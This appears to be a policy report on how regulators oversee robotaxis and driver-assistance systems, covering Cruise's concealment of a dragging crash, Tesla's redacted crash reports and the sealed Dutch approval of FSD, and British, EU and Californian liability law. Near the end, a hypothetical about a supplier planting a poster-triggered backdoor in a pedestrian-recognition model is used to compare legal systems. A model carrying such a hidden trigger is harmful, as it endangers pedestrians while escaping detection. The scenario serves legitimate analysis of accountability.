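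Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge that is hard to reconcile with that finding. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the offence as providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and this charge covered the written report to NHTSA rather than the DMV meeting. Still, Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, while prosecutors had no reason to favour either company.

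### How the omission came to light

City officials noticed the second movement as soon as they saw the full video, and asked Cruise about it. On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had said the car dragged the woman. Cruise did not respond, and *Forbes* published the story the next day. Quinn Emanuel believes this was the first public report of the dragging, four days after the crash.

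The DMV learned of it from another agency. California Local reports that a DMV spokesperson identified the agency as NHTSA. The DMV asked Cruise for the full video on 10 October, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The CPUC got the video only by formally requesting information.

The authorities discovered the omission quickly because Cruise had given some of them more information than others, and they compared what they had received. If they had all received the same shortened video, discovery would have depended on the photographs, the injured woman or an employee willing to talk.

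### The penalties

The authorities and GM took these steps:

- **24 October 2023:** The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, as the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced. The CPUC separately stopped it from carrying passengers, even with a safety driver, according to CalMatters (2023). Cruise soon paused driverless service everywhere.
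- **November 2023:** Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.
- **By January 2024:** Vogt and other senior executives had gone. Eleven people involved directly or indirectly in briefing regulators had left, and Cruise had cut its workforce by 24%.
- **June 2024:** Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. It had originally offered $75,000. SFist (2024) noted that the regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.
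- **September 2024:** Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* for its incomplete crash reports.
- **November 2024:** Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.
- **December 2024:** GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

NHTSA's order could have been more useful than the fine. It led Cruise to review its earlier crash reports and add missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes. It also required Cruise to report regularly on mileage by postcode, major software updates and known traffic violations, whether or not the police had issued a ticket. Such reports would help NHTSA judge whether a fix like Waymo's for school buses had worked. But GM gave up on robotaxis less than three months after the order,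 so NHTSA had little chance to use the reports.

### Would the penalties deter another company?

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by the time it withdrew. Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was also much larger than the fines, at $8 million according to SFist.

American authorities have punished other companies much more heavily for concealment. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion for misleading consumers and NHTSA about unintended acceleration, according to the Justice Department. The department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* records that GM itself forfeited $900 million the following year for failing to disclose a deadly defect. Cruise's omission concerned a single crash, and the company had given NHTSA the video within a day. Prosecutors also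 gave Cruise credit for cooperating and publishing its internal investigation.

Even so, a fine of this size is a weak deterrent. Suppose that admitting to a crash would cost a company $100 million in delayed expansion. If hiding it risks only the same delay plus a $2.1 million fine, hiding it is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 98%. If discovery would instead destroy a business worth $1 billion, the threshold falls to about 10%. The power to suspend a permit is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fines.

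Nobody can say how much of GM's loss came from the concealment. GM attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. The DMV had cited the car's behaviour as a separate reason for suspending Cruise's permits, so Cruise might have lost them even if it had been candid.

Prosecutors brought a criminal charge against the company but announced none against any individual. Some people lost their jobs, but executives who expect the company to pay any fine have less to fear than those who could be prosecuted themselves, as they can be in Britain for withholding safety information. Harsher penalties would do less to prevent reports like the paralegal's, which was incomplete partly because nobody had passed on what the engineers knew.

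### Records that no employee has to choose

The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., less than five hours after the crash. A regulator could require cars to send a fixed set of records to every responsible authority after a collision, before company staff decide what to show:

- speed, position and wheel movement, from 30 seconds before the first contact until somebody secures the car
- video from every camera over the same period
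- the type of collision the software registered, the manoeuvre it chose and the software version
- all communication with remote staff.

The speed record alone would have revealed that the Cruise car moved again, because it would have shown the car slowing from 18.6 mph to a stop, speeding up to 7.7 mph and stopping again. The video would have shown the woman's legs beside the rear wheel during that second movement. But the rules would have to specify exactly when the recording ends, because one that ended at the first stop would have left out the dragging, as Cruise did.

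An automatic alert should also rely on the car's measured movements rather than on how its software classified the crash. Cruise's software recorded a side impact and an ordinary pull-over, which might not have worried anyone. A simple rule flagging any car that keeps driving after hitting something other than a vehicle would have caught this incident.

Such a system still depends on the car detecting the collision. Cruise's car did, but a car that hit someone without detecting it would send nothing, and investigators would again need witnesses or other people's cameras.

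## Tesla: crash reports and approval files kept from the public

Cruise withheld facts from its regulators. Regulators in the United States and the Netherlands hold detailed files on Tesla's cars, but the public can see very little of them. Most of the files concern Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which are driver-assistance systems that leave a human driver responsible. Tesla's driverless vehicles are the Cybercab and the Model Y cars in its Robotaxi service. The driver-assistance cases are relevant to driverless fleets because the same federal order covers crash reports for both kinds of system and lets companies keep the same parts of those reports from the public.

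### Three fields that a company may black out

NHTSA's Standing General Order makes most of a crash report public. A company may claim confidentiality for only three fields:

- the name of the software version
- whether the car was within the conditions for which the system was designed
- the narrative, a written account of what happened.

In the order, NHTSA asks companies to keep such claims narrow and warns that it may reject them. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact so much when the agency's chief counsel can refuse.

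Tesla claims confidentiality for all three fields on virtually every driver-assistance crash report. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an ongoing investigation by an electric-car news site, counts nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of them, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of theirs.

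Until May 2026, Tesla was the only ADS operator that hid every narrative in its crash reports. It then refiled its Robotaxi reports with the text visible, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Six of the 17 cars were standing still when another road user hit them, and eight hit a stationary object, such as a pole, a kerb or a parked tow truck.

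In two of those eight crashes, a remote operator took over because the car was stuck and drove it into a metal fence or a construction barricade. The reports listed the ADS as engaged, so without the narratives an auditor could easily have looked for a software fault in crashes that a person caused.

### Two cars stopped on freeways

In October 2025 two drivers died in Arizona and Florida after their Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit them from behind. In both cases Electrek found Tesla's redacted report and matched it to the news coverage. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* sets out the Florida match in detail:

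| | Police and local press | Tesla's public report |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 9:25 p.m. on 6 October | A time in UTC (the world reference time) that converts to within minutes of 9:25 p.m. |
| Place | Interstate 4, near Lake Mary | The same interstate |
| Car | 2020 Model 3, stopped in the centre lane | 2020 Model 3, stopped, 0 mph |
| Outcome | Driver killed | Fatality |
| Driver assistance | No mention | "Verified Engaged" |
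| Software version | No mention | Blacked out |
| Reason for stopping | Unknown to the police | Blacked out, if the narrative gives one |

Florida is four hours behind UTC in early October, so the matching report had to show a time of about 01:25. Electrek also checks that no other crash that month fits the same report. In the Arizona crash, a pickup truck struck another 2020 Model 3 on Loop 202 in Mesa just after 3 a.m. on 31 October. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla's report again gave the speed as 0 mph and listed the system as verified engaged.

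Electrek suspects phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but it accepts that a driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. Under NHTSA's order, a system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, or even if an attempt to switch it on failed, so the label does not establish that driver assistance stopped either car.

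Two similar deaths in a month may suggest a common cause, but Electrek noticed the resemblance after the event, which makes coincidence harder to rule out. The hidden fields could show whether both cars had just received the same software version. If they had, an investigator would have good reason to look for a fault in it. The recorded data Tesla holds from both cars, including video from Mesa, would probably show why they stopped.

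By 15 October 2026 Electrek had confirmed nine fatal matches. One was a crash that killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, in which the press had never identified the car as a Tesla. The method works only for crashes that someone reported in enough detail to match, so it cannot show how common any type of failure is.

### The Benavides trial

Outsiders have obtained a Tesla's full crash data through a lawsuit, though it took years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

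Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) recounts what happened to the data, relying on Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts:

1. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video and sensor data, then deleted its own copy.
2. When the police asked for data, a Tesla lawyer told the investigator what to write in the request. Tesla then supplied call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot.
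3. The police took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where technicians said the data was corrupted.
4. Tesla told the victims' side that the data did not exist.
5. Forensic experts examined the computer and found metadata, which are records about a file, proving that the car had created the snapshot and sent it to Tesla. The company then admitted that it had the data.

According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, the snapshot showed that Autopilot was engaged and McGee's hands were off the wheel. This helped both sides somewhat, since it also confirmed that McGee was not paying attention. Techdirt's account is strongly critical of Tesla and includes little of the company's side.

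In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash (CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The estate and Angulo also share $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. It said its technology had nothing to do with the crash and asked for a new trial or a much smaller award (Fortune, 2025).

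Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business groups backed Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The case was still pending in August.

The award is more than 100 times the fines Cruise paid, but it is not a penalty for withholding data. Autoblog reports that the jury objected to how Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot, which encouraged drivers to stop paying attention.

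The experts succeeded because the police had the car's computer. A robotaxi belongs to its operator, who could repair it, scrap it or erase its data before anyone asked to examine it. To avoid losing the evidence, police would have to seize the car early, or regulators would need automatic crash records like those that would have exposed Cruise's omission.

### What employees have described

Former workers can reveal events that never appear in crash reports. Former Tesla data labellers, who marked up videos from customers' cars to train the software, spoke to Reuters for an investigation published in May 2026. According to the senators' letter, they described seeing cars nearly strike children, refuse to pull over for emergency vehicles and pass a school bus with its stop arm out.

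Such accounts can help investigators find failures, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. A labeller may remember an alarming clip without knowing which software version the car ran or how many miles the fleet drove without incident that week. Labellers may also see a disproportionate amount of bad driving if the company selects clips because something went wrong. An internal database would be stronger evidence, but an employee who leaks one risks being fired and sued.

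### Tesla's published safety figures

Tesla publishes its own safety statistics but withholds the details of individual crashes. Its executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026), the company said in a slide for European regulators that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver.

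The senators' letter lists four problems with the calculations, citing Reuters and the safety researcher Philip Koopman:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an air bag opened, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, a broader category. Suppose two equally safe fleets each have one air-bag crash and two tow-away crashes per million miles. This comparison would make either fleet look twice as safe as the other.
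- The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features.
- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over eight seconds before hitting it, NHTSA's definition includes the crash but Tesla's does not.
- Tesla relies on data that cars send after a crash, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it.

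All four choices tend to make FSD look safer. A corrected comparison might still favour FSD over human driving, but outsiders cannot make one without Tesla's crash records and matching mileage.

### A sealed approval in the Netherlands

In Europe, a regulator must examine the evidence and approve a driver-assistance system before the manufacturer can sell it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. RDW has since argued for approval across the EU but will not publish its reasons for judging the system safe.

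*Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) draws on emails between Tesla and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, obtained through a public-records request. Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024, and RDW told the reporters that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. RDW said it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done its own "extensive testing" on tracks and public roads, but it did not specify how it measured safety. European experts in vehicle-safety law told the reporters that RDW was withholding far too much.

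*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, in the emails, Tesla also urged RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Companies often haggle over inspection costs, and this does not prove that RDW cut any tests. But RDW could easily address the suspicion that it did by publishing a list of the tests it ran and the standard FSD had to meet in each.

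One of the main safety objections was that FSD can exceed the speed limit, which led France and Sweden to withhold support. Tesla agreed in September that the system could do so by up to 10%, but the Belgian advocacy group Johanna.be tested it and recorded speeds as much as 50% above the limit. Like the engineers who tested Volkswagen's diesels, the group could measure this without the approval file, but a rare failure would be much harder to find this way.

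Germany complained that the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

The EU vote that many expected on 6 October did not take place. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the responsible committee had set aside only 25 minutes for further discussion. The committee's next meeting moved from 1 December to 15 December (Prior, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, 2026). The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to list a possible formal vote (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026).

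Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Twelve had accepted the system nationally by late November, but they contain less than a third of the population, so Prior's headline makes Tesla sound closer to approval than it is. Tesla still needs the support of several large countries.

### The open American investigations

NHTSA can learn a great deal from a company's logs that nobody could work out from the redacted reports. In its investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in 2024, NHTSA estimated that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash in 59 of 109 cases. In a set of 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

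But NHTSA may not receive every crash report on time. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it told Tesla that numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crash, and listed more than 120 of them. It asked about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars, and crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but Tesla might not have passed on. Electrek described the investigation as still open in October 2026.

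Another inquiry, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns reports that FSD ran red lights and crossed into oncoming lanes. Tesla twice delayed its answers, according to The Next Web.

The other two files concern driverless vehicles. In AQ26002, the audit query into the Cybercab's certification, NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some safety standards do not apply to the car. One standard, for example, requires a foot control for the brakes. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Tesla got an extension to 30 October, and its public reply was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

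Some of the answers may contain real engineering secrets, but Tesla's legal argument for selling a car without a brake pedal is unlikely to be one. Other manufacturers and the public have an interest in knowing how the law applies, and NHTSA could ask Tesla for a version of the answers with only the technical details removed.

The second driverless file, DP26010, began with a petition from a member of the public, which NHTSA received on 23 September 2026. The petition alleged that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones and included links to three videos on social media. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened the file on 9 October, covering an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate.

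The file lists no crashes. As with Waymo and the school buses, the allegation reached NHTSA through video from outside the company. Three clips cannot show how often the cars speed in active school zones, but Tesla could calculate this from its logs by comparing each car's speed on entry with the limit.

### Tesla's case for secrecy

Tesla told NHTSA that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public, because competitors could use the data to judge its progress. This is plausible, since a rival with thousands of detailed crash narratives, sorted by software version, could see which situations Tesla's cars handle badly and how quickly Tesla fixes the problems.

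Crash counts alone don't show which driver-assistance system is most dangerous, because they also depend on how far each system is driven and how many crashes each company detects. Tesla accounts for 85% of driver-assistance crash reports, but Electrek itself believes that Teslas cover more assisted miles than any other make. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that a company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from social media two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. A company that collects little data may therefore look safer than one that collects a lot.

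This is a good argument for publishing mileage and explaining how each company detects crashes, but a weak one for hiding the narratives. Tesla looked better once people could read the Robotaxi reports, because they showed that other road users had caused many of the crashes. Waymo and Zoox have published detailed accounts throughout, which suggests that a company can compete without hiding its own.

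Tesla has also released crash data when the data supported the company. In 2026 a Model 3 ran off a street in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila inside her home. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) notes that a Tesla vice president published the car's speed, 73 mph, and wrote that the driver had overridden the system. The NTSB later confirmed that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Because the NTSB is independent, its confirmation gave the public better reason to believe Tesla's account. If companies alone choose which crashes to explain, they will tend to publish the cases in which the driver was at fault.

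### Access without full publication

Regulators can publish part of a file and withhold the rest. Consumer Reports proposes protecting genuine trade secrets while presuming that the details of a crash on a public road are public. A company could then black out the name of an unreleased sensor, for example, but not the fact that its car stopped in a lane with moving traffic.

NHTSA could replace each version name with a code that stays the same across reports. Suppose 12 reports describe cars that stopped on freeways for no clear reason, and nine of those reports list code K. If only a tenth of the fleet's miles were driven with K, that version deserves an investigation, and nobody needs its real name to see that. The codes would be far less useful without the mileage for each version.

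Some material is too sensitive to publish even in this form, such as full sensor recordings or an approval file that describes the software's design. Regulators could give vetted researchers access to it:

1. An independent panel approves researchers who have a clear safety question and no financial ties to the company or its rivals.
2. They work on the regulator's computers and cannot take the data away.
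3. Before publication, the company may ask for specific secrets to be removed, but the regulator decides.
4. Researchers report any urgent danger to the regulator immediately.

The third step needs a short deadline, or a company could delay an unwelcome result until a new software version made it look outdated. Researchers should also be free to publish how many crashes they examined and how many the company withheld, so readers can tell how complete the evidence is.

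Vetted access would suit the Dutch file, because researchers could check RDW's tests without handing Tesla's designs to competitors. It would help less with the two freeway deaths unless Tesla also supplied the recordings from the cars. Tesla writes its own crash reports, so researchers who read an unredacted narrative would still be relying on the company's explanation of why its car had stopped.

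## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: who answers for harm

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a company to be named as responsible for a driverless car before the car goes on the road, and people at that company can go to prison if it misleads the government about safety. American authorities usually work out who is responsible after a car has hurt someone, and they often depend on the company's own account. Most of the British Act is not yet in force, so no court has tested these rules.

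### Two companies and a person in the seat

Under sections 1 and 3, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Section 2 sets the safety standard at or above that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, which Waymo uses to assess its cars.

The Act then divides responsibility between three parties:

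- The authorised self-driving entity (section 6) answers for how the vehicle drives for as long as the authorisation lasts. This would normally be the carmaker or the software developer.
- The licensed operator (section 12) oversees journeys on which nobody in the car is responsible for it, and must detect and respond to problems. Rescuing a hundred stranded robotaxis, as in Wuhan, would be its job.
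- The user-in-charge (section 46) is a person who could take control of a car that is driving itself but is not doing so.

A company that does both jobs, like Waymo, could hold both company roles.

Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car drives badly. Section 48 removes this immunity in a few situations, for example when the car has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. The immunity also does not protect someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and insured. A robotaxi passenger is not driving and so needs no immunity.

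If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, it counts as a traffic infraction under section 44, regardless of intent. The government can then order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions (section 34), compensate road users (section 35) or pay a penalty that may depend on turnover (section 36). It can also suspend the authorisation (section 8). A British regulator could have responded to Waymo's first school-bus violation by setting a deadline for a fix instead of issuing a $300 ticket.

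### Prison for misleading the regulator

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) say that the laws on corporate manslaughter, fraud, and health and safety left gaps. The Act therefore creates several offences about information:

| Section | Who can commit the offence | What they must have done | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The company, or an employee named in an official demand | Ignored the demand or given a misleading answer | 2 years |
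| 24(1) and 24(3) | The self-driving entity, the operator, or an applicant for either role | Given false or misleading safety information, or failed to provide what the rules required | 5 years |
| 24(4) | Anyone | Destroyed, suppressed or altered required safety information in order to prevent accurate disclosure | 5 years |
| 25 | Anyone guilty under section 24 | Concealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone | 14 years |

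Under sections 24(1) and 24(3), prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and to avoid conviction the company has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions. In Britain, Cruise's incomplete report to NHTSA could therefore have been enough for a prosecution.

Section 25 would not have covered the injury to the woman whom the Cruise car dragged, because the company withheld the information after she was hurt. But if another Cruise car had dragged someone before the fleet came off the road about three weeks later, the concealment could have counted as the more serious offence.

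Regulations under section 15 may also require the company to nominate a person to be responsible for its safety information. Section 26 makes that person guilty of the company's offence unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. That person can be convicted even if the company escapes conviction by proving its own care. Section 27 covers senior managers, but only those who consented to the offence or connived in it, so prosecutors would have to show what each manager knew.

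It is less certain whether these individuals face the 14-year term. Section 25 applies to any "person" who has committed the section 24 offence, which seems to include them. But the Department for Transport describes this branch of section 25 as an offence by the company, and a company cannot go to prison. A court may have to decide whether the term applies to individuals.

### Inspectors who do not assign blame

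Part 3 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes. Under section 61, their purpose does not include assigning blame, much as in air accident investigation. Inspectors can demand records, order people not to disturb evidence, and search premises, usually with a warrant.

Section 62 lets them investigate any incident on a road that arises from an automated vehicle's presence and could have caused harm. A car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would probably qualify.

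The inspectors' independence is limited. Under section 60, they are civil servants appointed by the Secretary of State, who also authorises the vehicles. If the department missed a fault because its checks were poor, an inspector would have to criticise colleagues. The American NTSB is a separate agency and does not have this conflict.

### What applies in 2026

Part 5 of the Act, on permits for passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* notes that section 84, on civil penalties for breaching the permit rules, did not take effect with the rest. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives 7 January 2027 as the start date for the marketing rules, which will stop companies from calling a driver-assistance system "self-driving".

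The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The remaining provisions are due in late 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026).

Until then, a pilot without a safety driver needs up to three permissions:

1. A vehicle special order exempts the car from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended, and sets safety conditions.
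2. A listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 recognises that the car can drive itself. It also makes the car's insurer liable to anyone the car injures while doing so.
3. A passenger service permit is necessary if the car carries passengers. For a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority must agree.

Under the pilot conditions, a permit holder must report a collision or a dangerous near miss within 24 hours of learning of it. Applicants must also explain how they would guard against a malicious employee. UK Parliament's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026) adds that ministers widened data sharing so that emergency services know how to deal with the vehicles.

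The government can revoke the special order if an operator breaks its conditions. But if a company conceals a fault and someone dies before the rest of the Act takes effect, prosecutors will have to use the older laws that the department considers inadequate.

London's first robotaxi service does not use the new permits. Uber and the British developer Wayve launched it in September 2026 with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so the driver is legally responsible throughout the journey. As of 4 September, no operator had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London.

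Transport for London must consent before such a permit can cover the city. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for Transport for London to be given full power over these permits. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's streets.

### Tempe and the American position

No US federal law assigns responsibility this way. State laws on homicide, negligence and defective products decide most cases, and the first pedestrian death involving an automated test car showed how unevenly those laws can work.

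On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

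In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

The British Act would not have protected Vasquez either. Under section 1, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately, so the driver of a test car gets no immunity. The Act changes this only when the company is authorised to remove that driver.

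California police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car committed a moving violation. In 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and could only inform the company. Since 1 July 2026, police in the state have been able to send the company a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The notice carries no fine, but it goes on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notices also give a public authority its own record of violations, though only of those an officer learns about.

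A US federal law of 2000 also allows up to 15 years in prison for individuals who mislead NHTSA, slightly more than the British maximum. But prosecutors must prove that the person specifically intended to mislead NHTSA about a defect that has caused death or serious injury. Prosecutors announced no such charge against anyone at Cruise.

### The European Union's rules on compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It deals only with compensation and leaves criminal law to the member states. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

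The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether it comes with the car or in a later update. If an update the manufacturer controlled introduced the defect, the manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

Its rules on evidence are particularly useful against a company that holds all the records:

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
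2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

The presumption does not automatically cover the cause of the injury, although the court can also presume causation when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The original presumption also helps only if the court learns that the company has the evidence. In the Benavides case, Tesla denied having the crash data until forensic experts proved that it did.

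A car placed on the market before the cut-off stays under the 1985 directive unless someone later modifies it substantially. Two robotaxis with identical software could therefore be subject to different rules.

### One death under three systems

Suppose a small supplier sells a pedestrian-recognition model to a developer, which builds it into 1,000 robotaxis that a separate company operates. The supplier's director had a backdoor planted in the model that makes it ignore anyone standing beside a certain poster. Neither the developer nor the operator knows about the backdoor. A year later, one of the cars kills a pedestrian beside that poster.

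We assume that the British Act is fully in force and that the car is new enough for the EU directive to apply. We use California to represent the United States.

| | Britain | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the family | The car's insurer, which can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible | The developer and the supplier, each for the full amount; national motor insurance may pay first | Any of the three companies that loses in court or agrees to settle |
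| What the family must prove | The car caused the death while driving itself | A defect caused the death | A defect or somebody's negligence caused the death |
| Who could face charges for the planting | The director and anyone who knowingly helped | The same people, under national law | The same people, under state or federal law |
| Could the innocent companies face charges? | Yes, if their safety information was false and they cannot prove reasonable care | Depends on the country | Unlikely without knowledge or serious negligence |

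The British family has the easiest claim because it does not need to show what was wrong with the software. If the award is £2 million and the supplier has only £100,000, the insurer still pays the family in full and can recover at most £100,000 from the supplier.

The supplier would be hard to prosecute in Britain because it is neither a self-driving entity nor an operator, so it has no duty under the Act to tell the government about the backdoor. Section 24(4) would apply only if someone at the supplier had destroyed, suppressed or altered safety information that the developer or operator had to provide.

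Section 54, which applies in England and Wales, creates another offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, for dangerous interference that makes an automated vehicle break traffic law and kill someone. An update sent to cars already on the road would fit this offence well, but a court might not accept that someone "interferes with" a vehicle by altering a model before the car is built. Murder and manslaughter charges remain possible, though murder would require proof that the director intended to kill or seriously injure someone.

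The developer could itself be prosecuted, because it told the government that the car was safe. It would have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions, such as vetting the supplier and searching the model for backdoors. Since some backdoors can escape any practical inspection, prosecutors might argue that a careful developer would have trained the model itself.

In the EU, the same scientific result could help the developer. The directive excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. If the developer's defence succeeded and the supplier was bankrupt, the family would get nothing under the directive and would have to rely on national motor insurance or on rules that make the vehicle's keeper pay.

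A Californian court could hold even a careful developer liable for a defective product. However, the family might have to fight for the car's records, and most such cases settle. A confidential settlement could compensate the family without anyone learning about the poster.

In all three systems, the family can receive compensation without anyone discovering the backdoor. If investigators blame an ordinary recognition error, nobody will face charges for planting the backdoor, and the other 999 cars will remain dangerous. Compensation rules cannot solve this, so the British inspectors' power to investigate causes may do more to protect future pedestrians than the insurer's duty to pay.

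### Objections and replies

Critics of criminal liability worry that it will make companies less candid, because lawyers will check every sentence before an engineer can report a problem. The British offences punish false or missing information rather than the fault itself, so the nominated person is safer reporting a defect promptly. But an honest report can still put the company's authorisation at risk, because a single traffic infraction is a ground for suspension under section 8, and the company may have to report that infraction itself.

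The Act's protection for witnesses is also limited. Section 22 generally prevents prosecutors from using a person's statement against them if they made it under an official demand, but it makes an exception for the offences in sections 24 and 25, which an employee is most likely to fear. Britain could copy a protection in the American law of 2000, which spares people who correct a false report within a reasonable time, provided they did not know that the report would lead to a death or serious injury.

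A second difficulty is that small suppliers cannot pay large awards. The British insurer and the EU's joint liability protect the victim from this, but they move the cost to companies that may have done nothing wrong. The EU directive lets a developer agree not to recover its losses from a small software supplier, which helps small companies stay in business but gives them less financial reason to be careful. A developer can respond by demanding access to the training process or requiring the supplier to carry insurance, although insurers often refuse to cover deliberate harm.

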